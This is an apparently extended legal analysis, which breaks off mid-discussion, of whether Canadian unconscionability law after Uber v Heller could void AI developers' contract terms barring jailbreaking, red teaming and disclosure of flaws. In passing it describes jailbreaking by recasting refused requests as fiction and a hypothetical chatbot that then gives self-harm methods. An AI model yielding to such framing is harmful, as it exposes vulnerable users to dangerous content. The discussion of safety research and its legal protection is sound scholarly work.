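# Can unconscionability void AI developers' terms that bar safety research and vulnerability disclosure?

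## What do AI developers' terms forbid, and whom do they affect?

AI developers offer their systems to the public under standard form contracts, also known as contracts of adhesion, which one party drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, a person agrees to the contract by using ChatGPT. The contract also incorporates other documents by reference. The most important is usually the usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses.

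AI developers' terms forbid some of the ordinary work of safety researchers. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its flaws. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. Vulnerability disclosure means then reporting the flaw to the developer, to others affected or to the public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describe internal and external red teams that test the company's models for deception, jailbreaking and misuse, but an outsider who runs the same tests uninvited may be in breach of contract.

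Unconscionability is the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce an unfair bargain between unequal parties. Whether it could help that outsider depends first on what the contracts say, and they vary more than their critics generally suggest.

### Which contract a Canadian accepts

Canada matters because its Supreme Court set out an unusually broad test of unconscionability in *Uber v Heller* (2020). Developers often publish one contract for Europe and another for most of the rest of the world, and Canadians generally fall under the second.

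OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The general terms, which took effect on January 1, 2026, apply to everyone else. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same text in October 2026, according to its *OpenAI Terms of Use*.

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has two parallel consumer contracts, both effective October 8, 2025. Under the European version, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users contract with an Irish subsidiary. The American parent's version, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), gives residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan special cancellation rights, so it applies outside the United States. It is almost certainly the version that Canadians accept. Both versions incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which has been in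 force in its current form since November 12, 2026.

The French developer Mistral AI is a useful comparison because its wording is the bluntest. Its *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) took effect on November 28, 2025, and expressly cover Canadians as residents of North America. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* records several later revisions, the most recent dated October 12, 2026. The clauses discussed below are from the November 2025 version.

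### Bans on probing

OpenAI forbids "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". Its examples include bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations on the service, which OpenAI treats as abusive in itself. A researcher could argue that good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, is not illegal, harmful, or abusive, and that a court should read the examples in that light. That argument is reasonable, but the example doesn't mention the user's purpose.

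Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban on bypassing "any of our systems or protective measures". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more specifically prohibits users from intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model will read). The ban applies to anyone without permission, whatever their motive. The policy binds everyone who submits inputs to an Anthropic model, including through a cloud provider or another company's product.

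The section on computer intrusion in the same Anthropic policy exempts security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but this exemption does not extend to the jailbreaking clause. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the policy's current version, also introduced a rule about abusive behaviour toward the company's models. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026), the rule covers only "sustained and needless" cruelty and leaves users free to express frustration, criticise and test.

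Safety testers can also violate content rules. Anthropic prohibits using its products to promote, facilitate or glamorize suicide or self-harm, and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. A tester who asks Claude for methods to see whether it refuses is hardly promoting self-harm, but has done what the example describes.

Mistral AI's terms are much more explicit. Users may not circumvent security or moderation mechanisms or perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. The ban on testing applies whether or not the test gets past a safeguard.

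Google and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, have similar rules. Google's May 2024 Terms of Service listed jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as examples of abuse, and exempted only the company's own safety and bug testing programmes. Its separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, was less strict, as Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the benefits to the public outweigh the harm. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy required users to respect guardrails unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's approval.

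### Bans on extracting data and reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out a system's inner design from the outside. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all forbid it except where the law protects it. This ban matters little for most safety testing, because a tester checking whether a chatbot gives bad advice needs its answers, not its source code.

Restrictions on automated collection matter more because a convincing audit may need thousands of answers, since a model can respond differently each time it is asked the same question. OpenAI bars consumers from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic bars scraping, and also bars access by bot or script unless the user has an API key or other explicit permission. An API lets software query the model without a person typing, and Anthropic's is covered by a separate commercial contract. These clauses therefore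 allow a consumer to type 200 questions by hand but not to send them with a script.

Users can avoid the consumer terms by becoming business customers. Mistral's consumer terms allowed personal use of its API until August 2026. The company then restricted API access to business customers, according to ConductAtlas.

Business contracts also have extraction clauses. OpenAI's *Business Terms* permit customers to extract data through the API but forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone queries a model extensively enough to copy it or recover its hidden components. OpenAI has since renamed this contract. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), effective January 2026, refers instead to an "OpenAI Services Agreement", so the wording may differ for a laboratory that signs up today.

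### Bans on publishing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms do not expressly ban publishing a flaw, and Anthropic's usage policy doesn't either. In that usage policy, Anthropic invites users to report harmful outputs and does not require them to keep quiet afterwards. OpenAI's consumer terms incorporate a Sharing & Publication Policy. In that policy, as it stood in 2024, OpenAI welcomed research publications about its models, asked researchers to report safety problems and did not require advance notice.

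The closest thing to a ban on publishing safety research is a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbids using its services to engage in conduct that Anthropic "reasonably believes" exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". An unflattering safety report could well cause such harm. But the clause governs how a person uses Claude, and publishing a report on one's own website is not obviously a use of Claude. Anthropic would have to argue that the testing and the publication formed a single course of conduct. That reading is strained, but a cautious student without a lawyer might not want to risk losing an account over it.

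Mistral's terms go further in two respects. Consumers outside the EU must promptly report to the company any output they identify as breaching its usage policy or as dangerous for minors, and "where applicable" must delete it. A tester who complies fully gives the finding to Mistral and then deletes evidence from the account. For EU users, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that Mistral prohibited the "customer" from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI legislation required the report. "Serious incident" is a term from the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report such incidents, but Mistral's clause did not distinguish those companies from individual consumers. Mistral's November 2025 terms for Canadians have no equivalent clause.

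People accept real confidentiality duties in side agreements, in return for money or privileged access. In 2023 OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its rules required participants to keep a vulnerability confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The programme did not cover jailbreaks, but in 2025 OpenAI offered a bounty for those that unlocked biological-weapons information, under a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, outputs and findings. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned applicants that red-teaming projects often run under non-disclosure agreements. Artists with early access to Sora, its video generator, complained in 2024 that the company had to approve every output before they could share it.

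These duties bind only people who accept them. They still affect everyone else, because Anthropic, Google and xAI all require permission for lawful jailbreaking, and may grant it on the condition that the person stays silent.

Business customers agree to a general confidentiality clause. OpenAI's covers information that one side discloses to the other and that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. A laboratory can publish its prompts and outputs because they count as the customer's own content, but it might have to leave correspondence with OpenAI's engineers about an unfixed flaw out of its paper.

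### What the developer can do about a breach

The bans would matter little without the clauses that support them. Researchers are most likely to encounter the account-closure clause. The table compares the three consumer contracts with OpenAI's older business contract.

| | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer | Mistral AI, consumer | OpenAI, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for closure | OpenAI determines that the user breached the terms or could cause risk or harm | Anthropic believes that the user breached the terms; no notice needed | Breach, or use that could cause risk or harm; immediate effect | Credible risk of harm, or repeated or material policy violations; reasonable efforts to warn first |
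| Refund after a breach | None unless the law requires it | None | None unless the law requires it | None in general |
| User's duty to indemnify | Businesses and organisations only | Every user, even for an alleged breach | None | Third-party claims arising from use in breach |
| Agreed injunction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on the developer's liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

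An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses and legal costs. Anthropic's is much broader than the other three because a consumer must cover the company's losses from an "alleged" breach as well as a proven one.

Anthropic is also the only developer that asks users to agree in advance to an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. Courts normally require evidence of harm before granting one. Anthropic's users accept that any breach of the section on permitted use causes irreparable harm, and they agree not to oppose an injunction or demand that the company prove actual damage. That section requires compliance with the usage policy, so an unauthorised jailbreak would breach it.

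Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user it only suspects of a violation, although it says that triggering an automatic block does not by itself indicate one. If it closes an account, it may delete the user's material, which could include a researcher's data. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow appeals, but each company hears its own.

A business customer gets more warning but can face larger claims. OpenAI's business contract generally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches the section on restrictions loses that protection. Liability is still capped at 12 months' fees, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI could try to argue that the cap doesn't apply to jailbreaking because it is deliberate and therefore wilful misconduct.

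All these contracts also specify where and under what law disputes are to be resolved, and those clauses decide whether a Canadian court would hear the case.

### Do the terms deter research?

The complaint became prominent in 2024, when Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that developers' terms and enforcement practices, though aimed at misuse, also discourage good-faith safety evaluation, and that some researchers feared account suspension or legal reprisal for doing the work or releasing the findings. They proposed voluntary protections for researchers. The paper draws on their experience studying AI systems and a review of company policies. It is not a survey and does not estimate how many projects the terms had stopped.

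In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They broke Anthropic's terms, the most extensive, into individual clauses, checked the other four against that list, and sorted the results into 15 categories. They found that all five developers had rules on platform abuse, which includes breaching guardrails, and concluded that research into how easily users can get past guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance", whether or not it counts as red teaming. They also found that OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security uses but linked to no direct way to request it.

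Pandit and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the company Hugging Face, studied the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of an EU consumer. Two annotators independently answered 59 questions about each service using 21 documents archived on November 6, 2025, and an adjudicator settled 86 discrepancies. All six developers could suspend or terminate a user for a violation, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Five expressly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering. In the paper, Google is the exception, but the results table on the project's website, AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, marks reverse engineering as not allowed at all six. The company's 2024 wording suggests that the table is more accurate, at least if Google's general terms count.

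Both studies show that the prohibitions exist and that their limits are unclear, but neither measures whether they deter researchers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that interviews with affected researchers would be needed to validate their inferences about research. A vague rule backed by instant account closure plausibly discourages some people, but nobody has shown how many, or which studies the public has lost as a result.

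Documented account closures are scarcer than complaints about the risk of them. In one well-known case, the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from famous films. Gary Marcus and Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that Midjourney banned Southen without refunding his subscription after the first results appeared, and did the same after he opened a new account and reported more. Southen's work concerned copyright, but safety researchers fear the same sequence of testing, publication and account closure.

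Account closures for using a model against somebody else's systems are a separate category. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts behind an extortion campaign in which a criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations. A legitimate security tester whose work looks similar could lose an account by mistake. Such a tester would rely on the exemption for authorised security work or apply to Anthropic's verification programme for it. Neither the exemption nor the programme permits jailbreaking Claude itself. The legal argument about silencing criticism of a developer's own product is much weaker when the test targets someone else's system.

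### Two examples

Two hypothetical cases make it easier to see how the law applies to these clauses. Both involve a fictional developer whose contracts combine the clauses from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A student in Toronto pays for a monthly consumer plan and clicks through the terms without reading them. Worried by stories about teenagers who confide in chatbots, the student writes 200 messages in the voice of a distressed fifteen-year-old and types them in by hand. Most are plain requests for help. When the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the student sometimes rephrases it as fiction, and in some of those conversations the chatbot describes methods of self-harm. No real teenager takes part. The student sends the results to the developer, hears nothing for a month, and publishes a report that leaves out the methods and the exact wording that produced them. A week later, the developer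 closes the account for breach of its usage policy. Nobody sues, and the student loses the rest of the month's fee, the stored conversations and the chance to check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

The plain requests may not have bypassed anything, though the ban on soliciting methods could cover a few of them. The rephrased requests look like jailbreaking without authorisation. The extraction clauses do not apply because the student ran no script. Only the clause on reputational harm applies to the report itself.

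A university laboratory runs the same test on a larger scale. It has a business contract, which the university's legal office reviewed and accepted without asking for changes, and a research ethics board has approved the study. A script sends 20,000 messages through the API, as the contract allows, some with the same fictional framing. The laboratory reports its results to the developer and waits a month before publishing. The developer notifies the laboratory of a material violation of its policies, offers it a chance to stop, and suspends access when it declines. The suspension interrupts two other projects that depend on the same model, and the developer reminds the university by letter of its duty to indemnify.

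## What did the Supreme Court of Canada decide in Uber v Heller?

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app, and he accepted its terms much as people accept ChatGPT's. When he first logged on, the app presented a standard form contract of about 14 pages, and he had to click "I agree" twice before he could work. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), Dutch law governed the contract. Any dispute had to go to mediation and, if that failed, to arbitration, in which the parties pay a private decision-maker to rule instead of a judge. Both followed the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and the official place of arbitration was Amsterdam.

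Starting the process cost about US$14,500 in administrative fees, not including legal or travel costs. The contract did not mention this sum, and Uber had not attached the ICC's rules, so a driver would have had to look them up. Heller earned C$400 to C$600 a week for 40 to 50 hours of work. The fees, roughly C$19,000, equalled 60 to 90 per cent of a full year's earnings before tax and expenses.

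In 2017 Heller began a proposed class action for C$400 million, arguing that Uber's drivers were employees and that Uber had denied them the protection of Ontario's employment legislation. Uber asked the court to halt the case and send Heller to arbitration. The first judge agreed, but Ontario's Court of Appeal did not. On June 26, 2020, the Supreme Court dismissed Uber's appeal eight to one. Seven judges, in reasons written by Justices Abella and Rowe, held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable. Justice Brown thought it invalid for a different reason, and Justice Côté dissented. The court decided only where Heller could sue, not whether he was an employee.

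### Why a worker's case matters to consumers

Heller argued that the clause unlawfully deprived him of employment rights, an argument that could succeed only if he was an employee. He also argued that the clause was unconscionable, which did not depend on his status. *Unconscionability of Mandatory Arbitration in Contracts of Adhesion*, a comment on the Court of Appeal's ruling, drew the same distinction. The Supreme Court majority relied on unconscionability and did not decide the employment argument.

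The majority also said that the doctrine could apply to any contract. Its test drew on a concurring opinion in *Douez v Facebook* (2017), which concerned a consumer's contract with a social network. *Supreme Court Rules in Favour of Contractual Fairness and Access to Justice*, by CIPPIC, an internet-policy clinic that intervened in *Heller*, likewise places the case in a line of decisions that began with *Douez*. Nothing in the test limits it to workers, although Heller's work did affect the result because the majority measured the fees against his income.

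### The two-part test

Unconscionability comes from equity, the body of law that judges developed to soften the harsh results of strict legal rules. Courts first used it to protect young heirs and the "poor and ignorant" from one-sided deals. The majority said the doctrine's purpose today is to protect people who are vulnerable when they make a contract from loss in the resulting bargain.

Courts normally enforce contracts without asking whether they are fair, on the theory that each party is the best judge of its own interests and will refuse a bad deal. The majority kept this general rule. But the theory fits poorly when a ship's captain stranded at sea agrees to an extortionate price for rescue, or when an elderly person with a cognitive impairment sells property for a fraction of its value. The majority reasoned that a court can set such bargains aside without threatening freedom of contract,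 because the usual reasons for enforcing them are missing.

A claimant must first show inequality of bargaining power, which exists when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests in the contracting process. The majority gave no fixed list of causes, but differences in wealth, knowledge or experience may count, and so may a temporary predicament. The weaker party need not have lacked the legal capacity to contract.

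One common form of unequal bargaining power is necessity, where the weaker party depends so heavily on the stronger that refusing the contract would have serious consequences. The weaker party would therefore accept almost any terms. The classic example is a ship's captain stranded at sea, but financial desperation or a relationship of special trust can have the same effect.

The other common form is cognitive asymmetry, in which only one party could, as a practical matter, understand and appreciate the full meaning of the terms. This can result from a personal vulnerability or from dense or difficult drafting. The doctrine applies to ordinary online contracts mainly because of difficult drafting, which can keep even a user with no particular vulnerability from understanding the terms.

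The claimant must also show an improvident bargain, one that unduly advantages the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one. Courts judge this by the circumstances when the parties made the contract, such as the market price, the commercial setting and the positions of the parties. A party therefore cannot escape a deal merely because later events made it burdensome.

Courts look for different things depending on the kind of inequality. A captain whose ship is sinking would rather pay an extortionate price than drown, so almost any deal is an improvement, and the court focuses on whether the rescuer gained too much. Where the weaker party did not understand important terms, the court focuses on whether those terms unduly disadvantage that party. Such terms are unfair if, in context, they defeat the party's reasonable expectations or cause an unfair surprise. The standard is objective,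 so a claimant's own disappointment is not enough.

The two parts of the test can overlap. A glaringly unfair bargain may itself suggest that one party could not protect its interests, because people with equal power rarely agree to such terms. The majority said that fairness depends on the circumstances and that no formula could define it.

### The stricter test that Uber proposed

Uber asked the court to adopt a four-part test that appeal courts in Alberta and Ontario had used. A claimant would have had to prove:

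- that the transaction was grossly unfair and improvident;
- that the claimant had no suitable independent advice, from a lawyer or anyone else;
- that a disability or similar weakness, such as illiteracy, illness or inexperience in business, had made bargaining power overwhelmingly unequal; and
- that the other party knowingly took advantage of this vulnerability.

The majority thought this test narrowed the doctrine too much and distracted judges from the basic question of whether unfair bargaining had produced an unfair bargain. Legal advice, for example, matters only if it reduces the inequality. A lawyer can explain a confusing clause but can do little about a client's desperate need for the contract.

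The sharpest disagreement was over whether the stronger party must have knowingly exploited the weaker one. The first judge had rejected Heller's claim partly because he did not see how Uber had preyed on Heller. The Court of Appeal had inferred that Uber chose the clause deliberately to favour itself. The Supreme Court majority held that a claimant does not have to prove predation or knowledge. Deliberate exploitation may be strong evidence of inequality, but inadvertent exploitation leaves the weaker party just as badly off. The majority added that requiring knowledge would effectively shield improvident standard form contracts, because their drafters often never deal with the people who accept them.

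Heller might have won even under the stricter four-part test. A 2021 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, notes that the Court of Appeal had found the clause unconscionable under both that test and a two-part one. The Supreme Court's change matters more for later claimants, who may have no evidence of what a company knew or intended.

### Standard form contracts

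The majority did not hold that standard form contracts are inherently unconscionable, or that using one is enough to prove inequality of bargaining power. It called such contracts "both necessary and useful" in many instances. A business may already know the forms common in its industry, and an explanation or advice may clear up a customer's uncertainty. Some contracts also communicate unusual or onerous clauses clearly.

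The majority quoted Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for American commercial law, on what people agree to when they accept a form unread. In his view, they specifically agree to the few terms they discussed and to the general type of transaction. They also give blanket consent to the rest of the form, as long as it is not unreasonable and does not undercut the deal they thought they were making.

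The majority was particularly concerned about clauses on governing law, courts and arbitration that defeat a person's reasonable expectations by taking away remedies. It hoped that applying unconscionability to standard form contracts would encourage companies to make them clearer, less one-sided or both.

The majority found unequal bargaining power because Heller could not negotiate and was far less sophisticated than a multinational company. Even if he had read the whole contract, he would not have learned of the US$14,500 fee from its reference to the ICC's rules. The majority also found the bargain improvident because the arbitration fees were close to his annual income and out of proportion to any award that the parties could reasonably have foreseen. Justice Brown cited Heller's evidence that a typical driver's claim was for less than $100 in unpaid fees. Since Heller had to arbitrate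 before he could enforce any other right in the contract, the majority considered all those rights illusory.

The majority struck down the arbitration clause without striking down the whole contract, mainly on the ground that the law treats an arbitration agreement as a separate contract. In a footnote, it added that a court may find any severable provision unconscionable, and cited earlier authority on clauses that exclude liability. A safety researcher challenging a ban on jailbreaking would need to rely on that footnote, because the ban is not a separate contract and the researcher needs the rest of the agreement to survive to keep testing the model. The footnote is weak support for such a claim, and Moore, in *Controlling Fairness in Standard Form Contracts*, concluded that the decision left unclear whether claimants could generally attack a single term.

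### The dissent and Justice Brown's objections

Justice Côté would have sent Heller to arbitration on the condition that Uber advance the fees. She thought the evidence did not show that he was vulnerable. He could have taken as long as he liked over the contract, and he could have understood the arbitration clause but chose not to read it. He had also lodged more than 300 complaints through Uber's internal procedure. She wrote that people should expect any form of dispute resolution to cost money, and that the majority's approach "infantilizes individuals" by assuming that they cannot make rational decisions.

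Justice Côté did not think the bargain improvident either. Naming Amsterdam as the place of arbitration determined which country's arbitration law applied, but the hearing could take place elsewhere, and Uber had agreed to hold it in Ontario. The majority replied that Uber's later concession did not change what drivers had been told in the contract, and that a driver could not ask an arbitrator about the location without first paying the fees. Justice Côté also argued that the fees were fair because Uber would have to pay them too if it brought a claim. This is her weakest point, because a fee that would cost a driver most of a year's income is trivial for a multinational.

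Her broader objection, which is harder to answer, was that the majority had set the threshold for inequality of bargaining power so low that it was practically meaningless for standard form contracts. In her view, people could enjoy a contract's benefits and then plead unconscionability when asked to keep their own promises. She would have left reform to the legislature, which had already restricted arbitration clauses in consumer contracts and had recently reviewed employment law without doing the same for workers like Heller.

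Justice Brown agreed with the majority that the clause was invalid, but on public policy grounds, because it denied access to justice. He criticised the majority's version of unconscionability at length. He argued that almost every contract involves some inequality, and that the older cases required a vulnerability particular to the claimant, such as the captain's predicament. If a standard form could satisfy the first part of the test, judges could review the terms of every such contract for reasonableness. And if improvidence meant only an "undue" advantage or disadvantage, they would have little but their own sense of fairness to guide them.

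He also objected to judging a clause in isolation. Heller had received work and income under the contract, and the majority never asked whether those benefits made up for the arbitration clause. An AI developer could similarly argue that users get access to a powerful system, often for free, in return for accepting its restrictions.

The table compares the three versions of the doctrine.

| | Uber's proposed test | The majority's test | Justices Brown and Côté |
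|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Overwhelming imbalance caused by a disability or similar weakness | One party cannot adequately protect its interests | Significant inequality caused by a particular vulnerability |
| Unfairness | Gross | Undue advantage or disadvantage | Improvident bargain, generally judged on the whole contract |
| Legal advice | Claimant must have lacked it | Relevant only if it reduces the inequality | Not a separate requirement |
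| Stronger party's knowledge | Must knowingly take advantage | Not required | Must have known, or should have known, of the vulnerability |

### Is the test too vague?

In *The Expansion of Unconscionability* (July 2020), Girgis largely sided with Justice Brown, arguing that most standard form contracts could meet both parts of the majority's test. The majority had said that a standard form alone did not establish inequality, but had not explained what more a claimant needed. Girgis also doubted that Heller's bargain was improvident, because Uber's internal procedure was free and had resolved most of his complaints within 48 hours. Girgis argued that a legislature could weigh the competing interests and write detailed rules that companies could follow, whereas a court could only rule on one contract at a time.

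The *Harvard Law Review* comment considered the outcome predictable but the reasoning too broad. It argued that the majority could have relied on Uber's failure to disclose the fee, which was more unusual, rather than on features that most standard forms share, such as dense language and the absence of negotiation. The comment also argued that the majority had oversimplified American law, since few American courts would hold the process of contracting unfair merely because one side used a standard form.

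In *The Doctrine of Contractual Absolution* (2022), Moore criticized the Court for not requiring the stronger party to have known of the other's weakness. Courts elsewhere in the Commonwealth ask whether the stronger party knew, or at least should have known. Without that requirement, Moore argued, unconscionability no longer protects people from exploitation and simply releases them from bad bargains. Moore's example is a borrower who hides gambling debts from a lender, accepts a very high interest rate and later asks a court to cancel the loan. The lender would lose the contract because of a weakness it could not have discovered.

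That example is much less troubling for online terms. A company that offers the same long contract to millions of people should expect that most of them will not read it. Moore answers that the users know this too. If the weakness is failing to read the terms, the person who clicks is usually best placed to know about it.

The majority anticipated some of these complaints, arguing that requiring both inequality and improvidence struck the right balance between fairness and commercial certainty, since a claimant who proves only one still loses. Moore's *Controlling Fairness in Standard Form Contracts* also partly defends the decision. Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, Quebec and European countries have all legislated against unfair standard terms, while Canada's other provinces have no comparable general control. Moore thinks the court was right to try to fill this gap, but wrong to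 do so by applying a doctrine designed for individual victims of exploitation to mass-market contracts. For those contracts, Moore would prefer a doctrine modelled on the American one. Moore would also restore a higher threshold of unfairness, so that companies could better predict which terms courts would enforce.

The majority's reasoning is also weak because it suggests that companies could keep a harsh term enforceable by disclosing it clearly. Justice Brown made this point about Uber's fee, and Moore urged later courts not to accept disclosure as a cure. This matters for AI developers because some of their bans are fairly explicit. Anthropic's usage policy plainly requires prior authorization for jailbreaking, so a user who read it would be much less surprised than a driver who discovered the ICC's fees.

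Because the test is vague, neither developers nor researchers can tell from *Heller* whether a court would consider a ban on safety testing "undue". A lawsuit would settle the question, but researchers are usually less able than developers to afford one.

### The record since 2020

Soon after the decision, Waldman (2020) argued in *Unconscionability in the wake of Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* that the ruling would not lead courts to throw out large numbers of agreements. Later commentary suggests that outcomes have been more uneven, at least for arbitration clauses. McCarthy Tétrault's *Not At Any Cost* (2024) reported that Ontario's Court of Appeal had refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the standard form contract of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Mondaq's *Wasylyk v Lyft Pokornik v SkipTheDishes Restaurant Services Inc* described two gig work cases with contrasting results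 and concluded that the law remained uncertain.

In March 2025 British Columbia passed legislation voiding terms that stop consumers from joining class actions, which partly replaced the unconscionability doctrine in that province. Mondaq's *BC Cracks Down on Class Action Waivers and Other Predatory Sales Practices* noted that judge-made rules such as *Heller* still applied elsewhere.

No one appears to have published a count of how often claimants have used *Heller* successfully against other kinds of terms, such as usage restrictions, indemnities or account-closure clauses. Arbitration cases may be prominent partly because a company facing a class action usually invokes its arbitration clause at the outset, so a judge has to consider whether the clause is valid before the case can proceed. A company can enforce a usage policy by closing the account, and the user would then have to sue,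 perhaps over a month's subscription, to get a ruling. The lack of a well-known victory against a usage policy is therefore weak evidence that such a claim would fail. But a researcher who brought one would have to rely on the general wording of the *Heller* test, without a fact like the US$14,500 fee that made the test so easy to apply in that case.

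## Would a Canadian court hear the case and apply Canadian law?

A Canadian judge can rule on a ban on jailbreaking only if the user keeps the case in a Canadian court. Heller did so with some luck, because the Supreme Court applied Ontario law only because neither side had proved the Dutch law named in Uber's contract. A developer based in San Francisco could easily prove California law.

### Where the contracts send disputes

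OpenAI's consumer terms require "final and binding arbitration" of almost every dispute, after up to 60 days of informal negotiation. National Arbitration and Mediation, a private American firm, administers the case, and a single arbitrator hears it by videoconference if possible. The arbitrator must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California. California law governs the contract.

Users can opt out of arbitration by completing a form within 30 days of opening an account. They get another 30 days whenever OpenAI changes the arbitration terms, but that opt-out only keeps the previous version in force. Users who opt out of arbitration altogether still have to sue in San Francisco.

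OpenAI's terms make two exceptions to arbitration. Either side may go to court for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service. OpenAI treats bypassing its safeguards as abusive, so it could take a jailbreaker to court, while a jailbreaker who wanted the rule against bypassing safeguards declared invalid would have to arbitrate. Either side may also bring an individual claim in a small claims court, although OpenAI doesn't specify whether a Canadian one qualifies. Ontario's Small Claims Court hears claims of up to C$50,000, but it can generally order only the payment of money or the return of property. A user might recover a subscription fee there but could not get an account restored.

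Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, but both sides agree to litigate only in San Francisco, under California law. The last sentence of the contract adds that, by using the service, customers "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". Read literally, this means a Canadian gives up every right under Canadian consumer law by using Claude. Provincial legislation makes much of that waiver ineffective, but a user who doesn't know this may believe the waiver is binding.

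### Jurisdiction over a foreign developer

Ontario's courts have already asserted jurisdiction over OpenAI. A coalition of news publishers, including the Toronto Star, sued the company for copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court.

Canadian judges decide such arguments using a test from *Club Resorts v Van Breda* (2012). The plaintiff must show a recognised connection between the dispute and the province, for example that the defendant carries on business there or that a contract connected with the dispute was made there. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak to matter.

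In 2025 an Ontario judge found enough connections to Ontario for news publishers' copyright case to proceed against six OpenAI companies, and dismissed the claims against four others. Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, reported that the judge had relied on entirely virtual activity, such as crawling websites, advertising and offering services to people in Ontario, and objected that later Supreme Court decisions require a physical presence. Ontario's Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's appeal on November 13, 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). A month earlier, news publishers had brought a similar case against Anthropic (The Canadian Press, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026).

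A paying user in Toronto has an even closer connection to Ontario than the publishers did, because the user accepted the contract and received the service there. But the contract may prevent the court from hearing the user's claim. The judge in the publishers' case held that a superior court can hear any kind of claim unless legislation, an arbitration agreement or something similar removes its authority. The publishers sued as outsiders whose work OpenAI had copied, whereas the user has accepted an agreement that could remove the court's authority.

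Denying having accepted the terms is also unlikely to help the user. The publishers also accused OpenAI of breaching the terms of use on their websites, and the judge thought those terms arguably bound OpenAI even though it had only crawled the pages. Sookman criticised the judge for not asking whether OpenAI knew of the terms or had done anything to accept them. A person who clicks "I agree" when opening an account has a much weaker objection than OpenAI did.

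The Federal Court went the other way in another November 2026 ruling, striking out a proposed class action by authors against Meta. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), it did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States. The ruling matters less here because it applied a limit on Canadian copyright law, whereas a dispute over a closed account does not depend on where the developer trained the model.

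### Who decides whether an arbitration clause is valid?

Suppose the user sues in Ontario and OpenAI asks the judge to halt the case. An arbitrator normally decides any challenge to their own authority, including a claim that the arbitration clause is invalid. The Supreme Court of Canada had recognised two exceptions before *Heller*. A judge may decide the challenge if it raises only a question of law, or if it also involves facts but requires only a superficial look at the evidence.

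Deciding unconscionability usually takes more than a superficial look, because the judge needs to know the claimant's circumstances and the cost of arbitrating. *Heller* therefore added an exception for challenges that might otherwise never be heard. The judge first assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a genuine challenge to the arbitrator's authority. The judge then asks whether there is a real prospect that an arbitrator would never resolve the challenge. This second step involves some evidence but must not become a "mini-trial".

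The majority gave three examples of what might create such a prospect: fees that are high compared with the claim, a place of arbitration the claimant cannot reach, and a foreign choice-of-law clause that prevents the arbitrator from applying mandatory local protections, such as Ontario's employment law. Justice Côté objected that the legislation made no exception for contracts governed by foreign law.

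Video hearings mostly remove the problem of distance. OpenAI's terms link to the arbitration firm's rules but don't state the filing fee or promise to pay it, so a user would need evidence of the cost. Even a modest fee could exceed a month's subscription. The third example is more promising, because a California lawyer applying California law might not give effect to Ontario's consumer legislation.

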